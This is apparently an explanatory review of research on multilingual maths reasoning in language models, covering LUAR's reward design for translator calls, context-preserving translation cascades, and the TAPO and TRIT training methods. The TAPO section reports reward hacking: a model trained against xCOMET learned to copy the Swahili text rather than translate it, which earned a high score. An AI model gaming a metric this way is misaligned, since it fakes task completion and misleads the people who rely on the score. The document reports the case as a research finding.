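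Training starts by finding the questions for which a translation helps. With *d* as the share of correct answers in the untrained model's four direct attempts and *t* as the share in its four attempts with the reference translation, Kang and Kim label the translation useful when

*t* ≥ *d* + 0.5.

The questions are English mathematics problems that GPT-4.1 translated into Arabic, Thai and Swahili. The English originals serve as the reference translations.

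The first training stage teaches the model how to request a translation. For each of about 10,000 questions, Kang and Kim pick one correct answer for the model to imitate. They take it from the answers with a translation if *t* is greater than *d* by any amount, and from the direct answers otherwise. This rule is looser than the label because this stage is only meant to get the model to try both approaches. Using the stricter label instead lowered the final average from 54.4% to 53.7%.

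In the second stage, the model practises on another 10,000 questions. It answers each one eight times and decides for itself whether to call the translator. The reward depends on the answer, the call and the label:

| Answer | Did the model call the translator? | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Translation useful | 1.1 |
| Correct | No | Either | 1 |
| Correct | Yes | Translation not useful | 0.9 |
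| Wrong | Either | Either | 0 |

The bonus or penalty of 0.1 is small but matters because the training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the others for the same question, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers are correct, but four used an unnecessary translation. The rewards are 0.9 and 1, which become −1 and +1. Four wrong and four correct answers, all without a translation, would get the same two values. On questions the model can already solve, avoiding an unnecessary translation therefore counts as much as getting the answer right does elsewhere. If all eight answers use the translator, or none do, Kang and Kim drop the bonus or penalty.

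They also tried simpler rewards. When the reward depended only on correct answers, the model called the translator more and more often. When each call reduced the reward by 0.1, the model learned to avoid calls, and its average score was 50.3%.

### What LUAR gains and what it misses

Kang and Kim tested Qwen3-4B on three levels of PolyMath and on MMLU-ProX-Lite in ten languages. GPT-4.1 provided the translations. The cost includes both reasoning and translation and is relative to that of the original model.

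| Method | Average accuracy | Questions translated | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.9% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Selective Translation | 52.7% | 35.5% | 1.57 |
| LUAR | 54.4% | 20.3% | 0.93 |
| Full translation | 55.4% | 100% | 2.02 |

LUAR uses less compute than the original model because the training also shortened the average trace from 9,251 tokens to 6,623. With traces of the original length, it would use 1.21 times as much compute as the original model, still less than the other two methods.

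The average hides large differences between languages. These are the percentages of problems solved at PolyMath's low level:

| Language | Original model | LUAR | Full translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 8.0 | 87.2 | 88.5 |
| Yoruba | 8.5 | 56.3 | 78.4 |
| Swahili | 32.5 | 89.6 | 84.8 |
| Telugu | 66.7 | 68.0 | 81.9 |
| Bengali | 82.9 | 81.6 | 91.2 |
| Korean | 89.6 | 86.7 | 90.9 |

The results for Zulu and Yoruba are impressive because LUAR wasn't trained on either language. They may be somewhat inflated, though, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the Zulu and Yoruba versions of these problems and translated them back into English during the test, which may be easier than translating a native speaker's text. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, which has versions that people reviewed, LUAR raised the Zulu score from 41.0% to 65.2% but the Yoruba score only from 42.3% to 46.7%. Full translation reached 64.3%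 in Yoruba.

In Telugu and Bengali, LUAR missed nearly all of the available gain because it rarely called the translator. Kang and Kim looked at questions that the original model failed in all four direct attempts and solved in all four attempts with a translation. LUAR called the translator for 98% of these questions in Swahili, 94% in Zulu and 61% in Yoruba. The other languages had 66 such questions, and LUAR called the translator for only about two of them, because it had mostly learned to recognize difficult languages rather than difficult questions.

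It was somewhat selective about which questions it requested translations for in the two unfamiliar languages. In Yoruba, it requested translations for 23% of the questions that the original model always solved directly, compared with 61% of those that needed one. In Swahili, it requested translations for 80% of the questions that needed no help.

A fixed rule again does nearly as well. Translating every question in Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, with the original model unchanged, would give an average of 53.7%, compared with LUAR's 54.4%, but would mean translating 30% of the questions instead of 20.3%. Kang and Kim point out that such a rule requires knowing beforehand how much each language benefits, whereas LUAR identified Yoruba and Zulu automatically.

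Part of LUAR's gain does not come from translation. On the hardest of the three PolyMath levels, its score on the English questions rose from 23.2% to 30.9%. Ordinary GRPO training without a translator reached 29.3%. The shorter traces may have helped, because the test cut off answers at 12,288 tokens. In the earlier study by Kang and colleagues, which allowed 32,768 tokens, the untrained model solved 53.9% of these English problems.

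LUAR's lead over Selective Translation also depends on the model. With the larger Qwen3-8B, LUAR averaged 54.3% and Selective Translation, which called the translator more often, averaged 55.2%. LUAR still led on the two harder levels of PolyMath but trailed on the low level and on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

### What a separate translation loses

Both of these methods keep the original question in the model's context. Many systems instead use a translation cascade, in which each step passes on only its result. The first step translates the question into English, the second reasons and answers in English, and the third translates the answer back.

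*Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how translating first can cause an error. A Malay question asks which food people usually eat first when they break their fast during Ramadan. The English answer, "dates", is correct, but the last step receives only that word and translates it as *tarikh*, a calendar date. When the last step also receives the Malay question, it translates the word as *kurma*, the fruit.

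Seeing the original question can even help the system correct a mistake in its reasoning. In another example, the system is asked to name the main ingredient of *chanfana*, a Portuguese dish. While reasoning in English, it mistakes the dish for a Spanish one and answers lamb. In the last step, it sees the Portuguese question and corrects the answer to goat.

Mazumder and colleagues compared ordinary cascades with ones whose last step also receives the original question, its English translation and the English reasoning. They used three models and ten tests, covering 285 languages in all. The added context significantly improved results in 18 of the 30 model-test combinations and significantly worsened them in two. The gains were most consistent on open-ended questions that depend on culture. In further tests on such questions, passing on only the original question and the English answer often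 worked better than passing on everything.

The results for mathematics were mixed:

| Model | Faithful translations into English | Change on MGSM from added context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | −0.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | +9.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | −1.3 points |

Across all ten tests, the judge model GPT-5.4-mini flagged a changed action, condition, comparison or quantity in 7.5% of GPT-4o-mini's translations, 16.7% of Llama's and 19.1% of Mistral's. These are the errors most likely to cause a wrong answer to a word problem.

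Mazumder and colleagues argue that weaker models gain more because they have more mistakes to correct. Llama fits that explanation, but Mistral translated worst and still lost accuracy on MGSM. A model also has to understand the original question well enough to use it, so one that misread the Swahili in the first step may not benefit from seeing it again in the last.

Some of the improvement on cultural questions may come from an instruction to answer in the cultural context of the language, which was in the prompt for the last step with added context but not in the ordinary translation prompt. The mathematics prompts did not include this instruction, so it cannot explain Llama's gain on MGSM.

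For a word problem, it is probably safest to keep the original question at every step and use a strong model to translate it into English. The three models in this study are not reasoning models, and each did its own translating. A strong model like GPT-4.1 would presumably leave fewer errors for the last step to correct.

### Training the model to understand

Calling a translator does not change the model's own ability to read a language. Training the model on translation can improve that ability, but better translation does not necessarily lead to better answers. In *LLaMAX2*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on small sets of translated sentences. Translation quality rose sharply in low-resource languages such as Swahili, but scores on seven multilingual tasks rose by only a little over 1 point on average.

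Rewarding a model only for correct answers can raise its score without stopping it from misreading the problems. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this way on Swahili problems, and its score on the MGSM maths benchmark rose from 13% to 39%. But it often got the right answer after misreading the story. For example, it turned a problem about the fibre for a robe into one about 2 bird cages and half as much space for pet birds. It still correctly answered 3, because it had kept the numbers and the word "half".

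TAPO (Translation-Augmented Policy Optimization), developed by Huang and colleagues, rewards the translation and the answer separately. The model first translates the question into English, then solves it. One program scores the translation, and another checks the answer. Adding the two rewards together could penalize a correct solution for a clumsy translation. When Huang and colleagues tried this, about 30% of the training signals pointed in the wrong direction.

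TAPO instead compares translations with translations and solutions with solutions. It judges solutions only by the answer. The signal for translations comes 25% from the translation's own score and 75% from the answer. Larger weights on the translation score lowered accuracy.

The table shows the Swahili results on two translation metrics. ChrF++ measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation, and xCOMET is a trained model that estimates translation quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the translations from 0 to 100.

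| Training | MGSM problems solved | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 7.7 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 40.9% | 19.9 |
| TAPO with ChrF++ | 49.0% | 29.3 |
| TAPO with xCOMET | 45.3% | 0.0 |

With xCOMET, the model learned to get a high score by copying the Swahili text instead of translating it. Its translations were worthless, yet it solved more problems than the model rewarded only for correct answers. A model can therefore answer correctly without writing a good translation, and part of TAPO's benefit must come from something else. Even with ChrF++, the translations remained poor, and accuracy averaged over all MGSM languages was 77.1%, less than 1 point above that of the model rewarded only for correct answers.

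*Self-Improving Multilingual Long Reasoning via Translation-Reasoning Integrated Training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to models that reason in the user's language. Its method, TRIT, adds translation training to reasoning training without outside feedback or extra multilingual data. They report that TRIT outperformed several other methods by an average of 7 percentage points on MMATH, a multilingual mathematics test, in a score that counts both correct answers and use of the right language. Translation quality also improved by up to 8.4 points on the COMET scale. A comparison in *AdaMame* (2026) lists TRIT's rewards as accuracy, language, format and avoiding repetition, so TRIT does not appear to depend on a translation score that the model could exploit, as happened with xCOMET.

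In *Gained in Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues first fine-tune a model on translated questions and answers. A judge with access to an English reference response then compares pairs of the model's responses. The judge can rely on a correct English solution even if its grasp of the other language is weak.

TAPO's gains have not carried over well to reasoning models. Huang and colleagues tested it only on models with 3 billion parameters that don't produce long reasoning traces. Kang and Kim adapted the method to Qwen3-4B and trained it on the same Arabic, Thai and Swahili problems as LUAR. On PolyMath's low-difficulty problems, the Swahili score rose from 32.5% to 39.2%, but Bengali fell from 82.9% to 72.0% and Yoruba from 8.5% to 3.7%. The adaptation may not have suited the model, and more training in each language might help. But Qwen3-4B had little knowledge of Yoruba for training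 to build on, and it did far better when it could get a translation from GPT-4.1.
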